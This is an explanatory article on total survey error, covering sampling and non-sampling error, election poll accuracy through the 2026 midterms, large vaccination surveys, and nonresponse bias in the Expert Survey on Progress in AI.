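# Total survey error: why polls and expert surveys miss by more than the margin of error

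## What does a margin of error leave out?

A sample survey estimates something about a large group of people by questioning a small part of it. Pollsters usually publish the result with a margin of error. For example, a poll of 800 people might put support for a proposal at 52%, plus or minus 3.5 points. That margin covers only the error that comes from chance in who was sampled. Total survey error is the whole difference, from all sources, between a survey's estimate and the true value for the people the researchers want to describe. The term also names a framework, which Robert Groves and other survey methodologists developed, for listing those sources, measuring them where possible and deciding which are worth the money to reduce. The framework applies both to election polls and to questionnaires in which AI researchers forecast the future of their field.

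Biemer, de Leeuw and colleagues (2017) warn in *Total Survey Error in Practice* that a margin of error is too small whenever it leaves out a major source of error. Election polls can be checked against the vote count, and their errors are about twice as large as the stated margins imply.

### The formula and its conditions

For a percentage, the usual calculation is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

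Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer (0.52 for 52%) and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between one sample's estimate and the average over many samples of the same size. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives half the width of a 95% confidence interval. If researchers drew many samples and put such an interval around each estimate, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

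With 800 respondents and p near one half, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points and the margin of error is 3.5. The margin is widest when p is one half, and falls to 2.1 points for an answer that 10% of people give. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many respondents. The size of the population has almost no effect on the margin as long as the sample is a small part of it.

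A pollster can compute the margin of error from two numbers, but the result is right only under strict conditions that hardly any survey has ever met. The researchers must have a complete list of the target population, meaning the people they want to describe. They must draw names from it at random, giving each person the same chance. Everyone they draw must respond, understand the question as the researchers intended, and answer truthfully. Nobody may make a mistake in handling the answers afterwards.

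### From the target population to the published figure

Suppose a city council wants to know what share of the city's adults regularly cycle to work, but its questionnaire asks whether they own a bicycle. The council could measure bicycle ownership accurately and still not know how many adults cycle to work. This is specification error, which arises before anyone answers the survey, and reasonable-looking questions are prone to it. Tom Smith's *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective* (2011) discusses a question about whether people attended a religious service in the last seven days. The question works well for estimating attendance in a given week, but less well for measuring how observant people are, since a regular churchgoer may have been ill that week and someone who otherwise never goes may have been at a wedding.

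The council then needs a sampling frame, the list from which it draws the people it invites. If it uses the electoral roll, foreign residents without a vote can't be selected, and some people on the roll will have moved away. Such omissions and wrong inclusions cause coverage error. The statistician W. Edwards Deming's *Uncertainties in Statistical Data and Their Relation to the Design and Management of Statistical Surveys and Experiments* (1961) gives the example of a study of typewriters in businesses that uses a list without small firms. Deming argued that deciding whether such a list is good enough requires knowledge of the subject, and that statistical theory cannot settle it.

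A good frame can also become outdated. In the 1980s the US Energy Information Administration regularly compared its fuel survey with government transport records, and the two had always differed by 4%. When the gap grew to 7%, researchers found that new kinds of companies were making gasoline by methods the survey didn't cover. The case comes from the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Measuring and Reporting Sources of Error in Surveys* (2001), a review by statisticians from a dozen US agencies.

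The council then draws its names and, by chance, gets a few too many cyclists. This is sampling error, the only kind of error included in the margin of error formula. A second sample would have a different error, and a larger sample would probably have a smaller one.

Some people never open the letter, and others refuse to answer. If cyclists are more willing than others to answer questions about cycling, the estimate will be too high. This is called nonresponse error. Skipping the whole survey is unit nonresponse, and skipping one question, as many people do with income, is item nonresponse.

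People who do reply may misremember, misread the question or choose a flattering answer. For example, someone who cycled twice last month may report cycling every week. Measurement error is the gap between a person's answer and the true answer. Wording, question order, response format and the presence of an interviewer all affect it. Smith notes that people admit more undesirable behavior on a questionnaire they fill in alone, but that poor readers make more mistakes on one.

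Processing error occurs after the responses are collected. For example, a clerk types an age of 53 as 35, or a coder classifies electric scooters as bicycles. In surveys with complicated answers, analysts may also fit curves to the responses or combine them into one number, and their choices can change the result.

Analysts weight the responses last. If people under 35 are 30% of the city's adults but 15% of the respondents, analysts can give each of their answers a weight of two and shrink everyone else's weights. This corrects the age balance but not a surplus of cyclists within each age group. Analysts can also pick the wrong weights or forget to use them. All of these problems are adjustment error. Groves (2011), in *Three Eras of Survey Research*, called it "an unmeasurable hope on the part of the analyst" that the standard weighting methods meet the theoretical requirements for removing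 nonresponse bias.

### Bias, variance and the limits of a large sample

These errors behave in two different ways when a survey is repeated. Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, in *The total survey error framework*, explains the difference by imagining 1,000 repetitions of the same survey. The estimates scatter, and the size of the scatter is the variance. Their average may also sit away from the truth, and that distance is the bias. Statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error:

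mean squared error = bias² + variance

The root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the mean squared error, is in the same units as the estimate and measures the typical size of a miss. A larger sample reduces the sampling variance but not the bias.

For nonresponse, the bias has a simple formula of its own:

bias = share not responding × (mean of respondents − mean of nonrespondents)

Suppose half of the people the council invites do not reply, and 52% of those who reply want a new cycle lane, compared with 48% of those who do not. The survey shows 52% support when true support is 50%. This two-point bias is the share of people who did not reply, one half, multiplied by the four-point difference between the groups. With the same difference, the bias would be 3.8 points if 95% did not reply, and 0.4 points if 10% did not. Groves recalls that response rates often exceeded 90% in the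 early decades of survey research, and at such rates a pollster could mostly ignore the problem.

A low response rate does not prove that the bias is large, because respondents may differ little from nonrespondents. That difference can also vary from question to question within one survey. Analysts of a 1988 US education study obtained 14 key items from both participating and nonparticipating schools and found potential bias in three of the items.

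The table holds the bias at two points and varies only the number of respondents. The hit rate is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value, which should be 95%.

| Respondents | Standard error (points) | Margin of error (points) | RMSE (points) | Hit rate of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | just under 80% |
| 8,000 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 2.1 | about 5% |
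| 80,000 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 2.0 | practically zero |

With 800 respondents, the RMSE is √(2² + 1.8²), or 2.7 points. The interval contains the true value most of the time, but misses it about four times as often as it should. With 80,000 respondents, the council would announce 52%, plus or minus 0.35 points, and that interval would almost never contain the true 50%, which is about eleven standard errors away. Making the sample a hundred times larger reduces the typical error from 2.7 points to 2.0. A perfectly random sample of about 620 people, all of whom answered, would be just as accurate.

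A point of bias is no worse than a point of standard error. The biased survey of 800 people has a smaller RMSE than an unbiased survey of 200, whose RMSE is 3.5 points. A pollster who knew that the figure was two points too high would subtract two points, but respondents' answers alone do not normally reveal bias.

### From Neyman to Groves

The margin of error gained its standing through the work of the statistician Jerzy Neyman. According to Groves, Neyman's 1934 article convincingly showed that random sampling produces unbiased estimates with measurable sampling errors. Lyberg and Stukel, in *The Roots and Evolution of the Total Survey Error Concept*, call Neyman's work the first building block of a theory of surveys. According to Edwards, Maitland and Connor, in *Measurement Error in Survey Operations Management*, a figure for sampling error had become indispensable by the late 1930s.

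Neyman's result depended on the conditions above, and people who ran surveys knew how often those conditions failed. In 1944 Deming listed thirteen factors that affect survey errors and cautioned that one could not always tell them apart. Two years later the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published work on interpenetrating samples, which Lyberg (2019) includes among the key developments. This method splits a sample at random between, for example, several interviewers. Their results should differ only by chance, and any further difference is error the interviewers added. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Measuring the Accuracy of Enumerative Surveys* (1951), described the problem in planning a survey as measuring its total error, sampling and non-sampling together.

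Groves's 1989 book *Survey Errors and Survey Costs* treated coverage, nonresponse and measurement errors together and weighed them against the cost of reducing them. He and five colleagues later wrote a widely used textbook based on the same framework. *Total survey error* (2010), his review of the framework's history with the Swedish statistician Lars Lyberg, calls it "the central organizing structure of the field of survey methodology". According to the review, the framework's lasting value is at the design stage, when researchers are deciding whether to spend money on more respondents, on pursuing reluctant ones or on testing the questions.

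### What the framework cannot deliver

Groves and Lyberg acknowledge that the main weakness is practical, since researchers can estimate many of the components only by adding expensive steps that most surveys leave out. To measure response errors, for example, researchers must interview some people twice, check answers against official records or give random halves of the sample different question wordings. Comparing the final estimate with an independent source measures the total error directly, but only if that source is itself nearly free of error, which is rare.

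Adding up the components is hard as well. Careless interviewers can both push answers in one direction and scatter them, which adds to bias and variance. Different kinds of error can also be related. In income surveys, the very rich and the very poor are the most likely to be missing, and the rich who do answer make different mistakes from the poor who do. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology concluded that "no completely satisfactory method exists" for estimating total survey error, but it considered imperfect attempts well worth making.

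In the 1990s, US agencies often did not report even the parts of survey error they could have measured. Reviewers for the committee read a convenience sample of 49 analytic reports from 17 agencies and noted what each disclosed about error.

| Source of error | Reports that mentioned it | Reports that gave some measure or study of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 92% | 75% (sampling errors) |
| Unit nonresponse | 71% | 59% (overall response rate) |
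| Coverage | 49% | 16% (coverage rate) |
| Measurement | about two-thirds | 18% (special studies) |
| Processing | 78% | about 4% (coding error rates) |

The figure for nonresponse gives too favorable a picture of the agencies, because the response rate is only one of the two factors in nonresponse bias. The response rate can also be uncertain. For a 1996 telephone survey on education, the analysts could not tell whether 9,452 of the 161,446 numbers they had dialed belonged to households. The response rate ranged from 65.4% to 73.2%, depending on how they treated those numbers.

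Smith's objections are more conceptual. He points out that every major account of the framework since Deming's lists different errors, and that some errors fit in more than one category. For example, interviewers often choose whom to question within a household, so part of their error is sampling error. He does not think one fixed list is necessary, but he wants the lists to be as complete as possible, since researchers will not try to reduce an error they have left out. He also wants more attention to how errors interact. A man who went to the hospital seven times may report six visits, and the interviewer may hit the seven key by mistake, so that two errors produce a correct record. Smith suspects that one error more often causes another, as when poorly trained interviewers garble the questions and respondents then make mistakes. Researchers rarely know whether spending money on better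 training instead of a larger sample would reduce the total error.

Smith's sharpest point is that two survey results can differ without either being an error. In the 2008 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, 25.4% of respondents wanted more government spending on "welfare" and 70.2% wanted more on "assistance to the poor". If both questions measure the same opinion, at least one result is badly wrong. But they may be different questions with different true answers, just as water boils at 212°F at sea level and at 202°F in Denver. Smith would keep "error" for differences between measured and true values, and call the wider category "total survey measurement variation". The new name has little to recommend it, but the distinction matters to anyone who uses the figures, because if the questions are different, averaging the results will not show what Americans "really"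 think.

A record could in principle show which answer about car ownership or hospital visits is right, but no such record exists for attitudes. Smith defines the true value of an attitude as the response a person would give if there were no mismeasurement, and he accepts that on an obscure topic the true value may be "don't know" or may change easily.

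## How far do election polls miss the actual result?

Elections are the best place to measure total survey error because many pollsters estimate the same result within a few weeks, and their estimates can then be compared with the official count. Most other surveys can't be checked this way. A single poll may miss by three points by chance, but if twenty polls of the same race all miss by about three points in the same direction, they almost certainly share a bias.

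### State polls from 1998 to 2014

In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls that ended in the last three weeks of a campaign with the results of 608 state-level races. They took the Republican share of the two-party vote in each poll, leaving out undecided voters and small parties, and subtracted the Republican share in the actual result.

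| Office | Polls | Races | RMSE (points) | RMSE expected from random sampling | Hit rate of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 1,646 | 241 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% |
| Governor | 1,079 | 188 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% |
| President (by state) | 1,496 | 179 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% |

Across all offices the RMSE was about 3.5 points. A stated margin of error of 3.5 points implies an RMSE of only 1.8, so the polls missed by about twice as much as that margin implies. The presidential polls were much more accurate than the others. The paper suggests that this may be because turnout is easier to predict in presidential years or because pollsters put more money into these polls.

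Some of the gap comes from how pollsters calculate the margin of error. Weighting the answers increases the standard error, by about 30% for some leading polls, but most pollsters publish the margin for a simple random sample. Accounting for weighting would widen a margin of 3.5 points to about 4.6. A margin that reflected these polls' actual errors would have been nearly 7 points.

Over the whole period the polls favored neither party, since their errors centered on zero. This could mean that the polls of each race scattered widely around the truth. It could also mean that they missed together, too Republican in one race and too Democratic in the next. To separate the two, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues fitted this model:

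yᵢ ~ Normal(pᵢ, σᵢ²)

logit(pᵢ) = logit(vᵣ) + αᵣ + βᵣtᵢ

σᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ + τᵣ²

Here yᵢ is the Republican share in poll i, nᵢ is its number of respondents, and vᵣ is the actual Republican share in race r. The poll's expected result, pᵢ, differs from vᵣ by a bias common to all polls of the race. On election day that bias is αᵣ, and the term βᵣtᵢ lets it change with the time tᵢ between the poll and the election. The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), keeps the shares between 0 and 100%. The last line gives the variance of the polls around pᵢ, which is the usual sampling variance plus an excess variance τᵣ² from weighting and differences between pollsters' methods.

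A post in the *Survey Statistics* series on Andrew Gelman's blog uses the example of an October 2012 poll of 609 respondents in Tennessee. The poll put the Republican share at 63.4%, and the result was 60.4%. The standard error was 2.0 points, so chance alone could explain the 3-point miss. Finding out how much of it was bias requires the other polls of the race.

The average absolute bias was 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. When the researchers ran the model on simulated polls with no bias, it estimated an average of 0.2 points, so the method itself adds very little bias.

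### Why polls of the same race miss together

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues mainly blame coverage and nonresponse. Pollsters want to survey the people who will vote, but no list of them exists before the election. They therefore guess who will turn out, often with similar questions, so an unexpected turnout skews all their polls at once. They also correct for nonresponse in similar ways. Supporters of a candidate who is behind are less likely to answer, even after adjustment for age, sex and other demographics, and most pollsters did not correct for this. Some respondents may also misreport whom they support.

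The researchers examined 7,040 polls from the last 100 days of campaigns and found that the typical error was about the same one month before the election as one week before. This is good evidence against the explanation that voters gradually changed their minds after the polls, though a swing in the final weekend would affect all of these polls alike. Biases for different offices in the same state were also moderately correlated (0.39 to 0.50), as they would be if pollsters had misjudged who would turn out.

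The bias did not grow over the period, although typical response rates fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012. The researchers suggest that weighting corrects much of the error from nonresponse but little of the error from uncertain turnout.

### Averaging twenty polls

Averaging reduces the scatter but not the shared bias. Suppose twenty pollsters each question 800 people, and all twenty polls have a bias of 2 points. Each poll alone has an RMSE of 2.7 points, like the cycle-lane survey. The average of the twenty has a standard error of 1.8/√20, or 0.4 points, and its RMSE is

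√(2² + 0.4²) = 2.04 points

Averaging twenty polls removes only about a quarter of a single poll's typical error because the bias they share, in the paper's words, "persists unchanged, even when averaging over a large number of surveys". Treating the average as one random sample of 16,000 people would give a margin of error of 0.8 points, and that interval would almost never contain the actual result.

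Polls in different states can also share a bias. On the day before the 2016 presidential election, the *New York Times* gave Hillary Clinton an 85% chance of winning. Donald Trump beat the forecasts by only about 2 points, but he did so in nearly all the swing states.

### The record from 2016 to 2024

Later assessments mostly report the error on the lead, the gap between the two main candidates. Pollsters call this gap "the margin", which is easy to confuse with the margin of error. If a poll shows 52% to 48% and the result is a tie, the error is 2 points on each candidate's share and 4 points on the lead. Errors on the lead therefore need to be halved for comparison with the figures above. For the same reason, a poll with a stated margin of error of 3.5 points has a margin of error of about 7 points on the lead.

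An October 2025 review by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) found that 611 polls from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign missed the actual lead by an average of 3.3 points, compared with 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. State-level presidential polls were more accurate in 2024 than in any presidential election since 1944.

The task force also calculated signed errors, in which misses in opposite directions cancel. The polls overstated the Democrats' lead by 2.7 points in 2024, 4.6 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2016. In the midterms, the signed error was only 0.1 points toward the Democrats in 2018 and 0.6 toward the Republicans in 2022. A small signed error means that the polls did not lean one way overall, though individual polls may still have been inaccurate.

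The 2024 polls were closer to the result, but their errors ran more consistently in one direction than in 2016. The signed error was about 80% of the absolute error, compared with about 60% in 2016. The task force found no evidence of herding, or adjusting a poll to match competitors' results. It attributes the small spread among polls to the many pollsters who had begun to sample or weight by party and past vote. The polls still reached too few Republicans in Republican-leaning areas and overstated Hispanic support for the Democrats. Most pollsters also assumed that the distribution of turnout would be similar to 2020, but turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Biden.

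Senate polls have followed the same trend for longer. *Electoral predictors of polling errors* (Chen, Körtner and colleagues, 2023) extends the model of Shirani-Mehr and colleagues to Senate elections from 1990 to 2022. The final version covers 6,375 polls of 318 elections (replication data in Chen, 2025) and finds "an overall trend toward smaller but more uniform errors". In the 1990s the direction of the bias varied from state to state. From 2014 to 2020 the biases were mostly moderate and mostly against Republicans, but this pattern disappeared in 2022. The 2023 preprint calls uniform bias with low variance probably the worst case, because agreement among the polls makes people confident in a wrong figure.

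### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026 the polls erred in the other direction, with polling averages understating the Democrats' lead by 3.5 points, according to *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026). The typical miss since 1998 is 2.8 points, and only 2020, 1998 and 2016 were worse. Democrats did better than their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, by almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina. National polls put them about 9 points ahead in the House vote, which they were on course to win by about 14.

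In *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, a Pew Research Center analysis of 27 Senate and governor races, Keeter (2026) also found that polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage. The average difference was about 4 points, according to preliminary figures from that analysis reported by the news site Fingerlakes1.com in *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026). Democrats beat their polling averages by at least 2 points in 23 of the 27 races.

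Whether this was a failure depends on what polls are for. The Kansas Press Association's *I study polling failures* (2026) argues that the crucial test is whether polls broadly indicate how people will vote, and that these polls largely passed. They did point to large Democratic gains. But *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) notes that the averages had the wrong candidate ahead in the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race, which are clear failures even by that standard.

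Morris thinks pollsters reached the right people and then misjudged which of them would vote. Respondents to his poll who said they would definitely vote had backed Kamala Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, and a large survey of actual voters put that figure at about 5. These respondents favored Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, close to the result. Morris concedes that his test would miss some kinds of nonresponse, for example if Trump voters who had switched sides were less willing to take surveys.

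Past attempts to fix the polls may have contributed to the miss. Neal Rothschild (2026) points out in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* that many pollsters now weight by party or past vote because they had underestimated Trump three times. Trump won in 2024 by 1.5 points, but the people who voted in 2026 had favored Harris by about 5. A pollster who weighted a sample of likely voters to match the 2024 result would have made it far too Republican. In an early analysis, Keeter considered it too soon to settle the cause, and the evidence for turnout as a cause comes largely from one pollster's data.

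The reversal also shows the danger of correcting a poll by the previous election's error. Shifting the 2026 averages by 2024's error of 2.7 points would have increased the miss from 3.5 points to about 6. Before the election, Morris's newsletter Strength In Numbers (2026) tested this kind of correction on past Senate polls. The corrected averages were not systematically better than the originals and in many cases were worse.

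### Very large surveys of vaccination

Official records occasionally provide a similar check outside elections. In early 2021, three online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the survey results with the CDC counts.

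| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 per week | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. Ipsos had recruited its panel by mail from a list of postal addresses and gave internet access to people who had none. Facebook invited its active users. Bradley and colleagues explain the failure of the large surveys with an exact formula:

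error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents, σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and ρ is the correlation between responding to the survey and being vaccinated. Random sampling keeps this correlation close to zero. With about 255 million American adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, and σ is about one half. A correlation of 0.01 then produces an error of 16 percentage points, about the typical error of a random sample of ten people. The researchers calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

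The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and its weighted sample had far too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Census survey did weight by education and race and still missed by 14 points.

The surveys also failed to measure change reliably. A constant bias cancels when researchers compare one month with the next, but these biases grew from a few points in January to 14 and 17 points in May. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) found similar errors when it checked 34 German surveys of people aged 18 to 59 against official vaccination rates. The official figure fell outside the confidence intervals of 29 surveys, and the median error was 9.8 points.

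### Does doubling the margin of error work?

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' result has led to a rule of thumb of doubling the stated margin. In January 2026 a commenter on Gelman's blog called the rule "a bit nonsensical", because bias does not usually shrink as the sample grows. Large opt-in surveys often have small stated margins and large errors. Gelman agreed, replying that the factor of two had been a convenient summary of the 2018 results and that treating it as a general rule was "problematic".

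The commenter is right, and even the 2018 data show it. The ratio of actual to expected RMSE was nearly 1.9 for Senate and governor polls but only 1.25 for presidential polls. With a constant bias of 2 points, the rule is too cautious for a small poll and fails completely for a huge one:

| Respondents | Stated margin (points) | Doubled margin (points) | Hit rate of the doubled interval |
|---|---|---|---|
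| 800 | 3.5 | 6.9 | over 99% |
| 8,000 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 63% |
| 80,000 | 0.35 | 0.69 | practically zero |

For the Facebook survey, doubling would have widened the margin to about half a point, against an error of 17.

The rule held up for ordinary polls in 2026. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the sample sizes, margins and errors of final polls in six close Senate races. Of 21 polls by the *New York Times*/Siena, AtlasIntel, YouGov and InsiderAdvantage, 11 missed the lead by more than the stated margin of error, but that margin applies to one candidate's share. The margin for a lead is roughly twice as large, and only four polls missed by more than that, one of them barely. Doubling the margin again, to four times the stated figure, covers all 21. This count leaves out Emerson, which did worst. The polls are also not independent tests, because they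 cover the same few races.

In Texas, where the Democrat won by 12.1 points, larger polls were not more accurate. The *Times*/Siena poll of 1,215 people missed the lead by 5.0 points, AtlasIntel's poll of 1,678 by 6.2, and YouGov's poll of 2,141 by 8.1.

A better method is to add a term for bias that does not depend on the sample size:

total margin = 1.96 × √(standard error² + typical bias²)

With a typical bias of 2 points, this gives a margin of error of 5.2 points for 800 respondents, 4.1 for 8,000 and 3.9 for 80,000. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues recommend a similar adjustment, using historical averages in place of the current election's unknown bias. They found that the size of the bias was fairly stable from one election cycle to the next. Its direction has been much harder to predict, so past errors justify widening the interval around a poll's estimate but not shifting the estimate.

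## Who is missing from surveys of AI researchers, and could they change the result?

Pollsters can eventually check their figures against a vote count, but there is no official record of what AI researchers think. Judging how wrong a survey of them might be therefore requires reasoning about the people who did not answer.

The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In late 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon", and the group does not seem to have published them since. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the field, lists the first three rounds but not the fourth.

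The 2023 round is therefore the latest with results. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe collecting the names of people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

| Stage | People | Share of listed authors |
|---|---|---|
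| Authors listed | about 21,800 | 100% |
| Email address found | 20,066 | 92% |
| Address worked | 18,459 | 85% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 15% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 13% |

The published response rate is 15% because it counts only working addresses. The researchers offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. They had first tested the offer on a small pilot group, which responded at a substantially higher rate than an unpaid group. They also sent an announcement and at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

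The result that made headlines concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. Among respondents, 58% put the chance of that outcome at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more.

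### Who counts as an AI researcher?

The list is a good sampling frame for authors at these six venues, apart from the 15% whom the researchers could not reach by email. It is a worse frame for "AI experts", the group many readers think the results describe. Half of the respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less. A student with one accepted paper could take part, but someone who had trained large models at a company for a decade without publishing could not.

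Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list also leaves out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers at those conferences might worry more about present harms and less about extinction, but the survey has no data on them.

Grace and colleagues tested one change of frame. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added four venues. Respondents from the added venues had very similar opinions to those from the original two, and the two groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by about three months. This suggests that the choice among technical venues matters little, but the comparison doesn't cover people who don't publish at such venues. As with the small firms missing from Deming's list of businesses, no statistical formula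 can settle whether their absence matters.

Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development. We can't tell from the signatures what share of their colleagues agree.

The sampling frame may also be biased in the opposite direction. According to the April 2026 review, expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This seems plausible for any list of people who chose a career in AI, and it would affect forecasts of fast progress more directly than forecasts of catastrophe.

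A list of 2022 authors also goes out of date. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers may well have changed their minds in three eventful years, but the two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the gap between the figures does not measure that change.

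### What the margin of error covers

Everyone on the 2023 list with an email address got an invitation, so authors were not randomly sampled. Applying the usual formula to the 38%, with the 2,704 people who answered that question, gives a margin of error of 1.8 points. That margin would be right if the people who responded were a random selection from the list, which is in doubt.

To keep the survey short, the software randomly assigned most questions to only some of the respondents. One question about extinction within 100 years went to about 655 people, and 41% of them put the chance at 10% or more. The margin of error of 3.8 points describes how far those 655 might differ from the other respondents, but it does not cover the people who never responded.

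The 95% confidence band that Grace and colleagues draw around their combined HLMI forecast also doesn't account for nonresponse or the chance that the average respondent is wrong. A reader could easily mistake it for a range of dates within which HLMI will probably arrive. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, and they explain in the caption that this was because the larger sample made them more confident about "the average respondents' views", not because the predictions had converged.

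### Comparing respondents with nonrespondents

The researchers looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. This is more than most surveys do, and it turned up some real differences:

- People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents.
- Women were 66% as common, at around one in ten of either group.
- People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee.
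- People in Asia were 84% as likely.

The first figure implies that only about 10% of the invited industry researchers responded, against more than 15% of everyone else.

These gaps bias the result only if the groups hold different opinions. Industry and academic respondents both gave a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes. Women expected fewer extreme outcomes in either direction. But even if their answers differed from men's by 20 points, raising their share of the sample by four points would move an estimate by less than one point. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe and North America, so their low participation probably made the results slightly less alarming.

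Mitchell suspected that the survey attracts junior people, who have less email to answer. She was right, but this seems to have little effect on the result. Of respondents with over 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, almost the same as in the whole sample. Among those with 20 or more years in their current field, the figure was lower, at 48%.

These comparisons between groups can't show whether, among academics of the same age, sex and country, the worried ones were more likely to respond. The surplus of cyclists within each age group was the same kind of problem.

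### How much selection would it take?

One can still work out how strong such selection would have to be. The calculation below does not come from Grace and colleagues. Let s be the share of respondents who hold some view, and r the number of times as likely people with that view are to respond as people without it. Then

true share = s / (s + r(1 − s))

If people who see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be 0.38 / (0.38 + 2 × 0.62), or 23%.

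| Response ratio r | True share giving at least 10% | True share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 73% |
| 1 (no selection) | 38% | 58% |
| 1.4 | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 41% |
| 3 | 17% | 32% |

If researchers who give at least a 5% chance were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, only half of all researchers would give at least 5%, and at any higher ratio the median would fall below 5%. A modest difference in response rates would produce that ratio, such as 17.5% for the more worried half and 12.6% for the less worried half. But the true share giving at least a 10% chance could be as low as one in ten only if worried researchers were 5.5 times as likely to respond, with response rates of about 57% and 10%.

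We can get a sense of scale by applying the same formula to surveys whose errors are known, treating the whole error as selection. A poll that shows 52% when the truth is 50% has a ratio of 1.08. The Facebook vaccine survey, which was 17 points too high, has a ratio of at least 2. ESPAI's ratio is probably between these. Unlike the Facebook survey, it had a defined list and paid its respondents, but some invitees have strong feelings about a survey on this subject.

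So selection could easily shift the headline median, but it is unlikely to overturn the finding that a substantial minority of researchers see a serious risk. Concerned researchers could also have been less likely to respond, in which case both shares are too low.

### The critics and Grace's replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Mitchell ignored the invitation, as she generally ignores emails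 from strangers asking her to do more work.

Dietterich is the kind of nonrespondent who causes bias, since he stayed out because of his opinions. Mitchell refused for reasons unrelated to the topic, and van Erven's answers are in the data despite his objections. Three people are too few to show which kind is more common.

Grace has several replies, most of them in the FAQ. One is that few people dropped out. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and people answered an average of 96% of the questions they saw. AI Impacts works through a worst case in which the least concerned 5% quit and another 5% skipped the extinction question, and the median answer to that question is still 5%. Skeptics who began the survey and left in disgust therefore can't explain the result. This defense would have been weaker in 2022, when only 73% finished and 48% gave at least a 10% chance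 to extremely bad outcomes.

Completion rates also leave out the 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. This group is large enough to matter. If all of them would have given less than 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%. It is very unlikely that they all would have, because human extinction did not come up until the third page and many had probably left by then.

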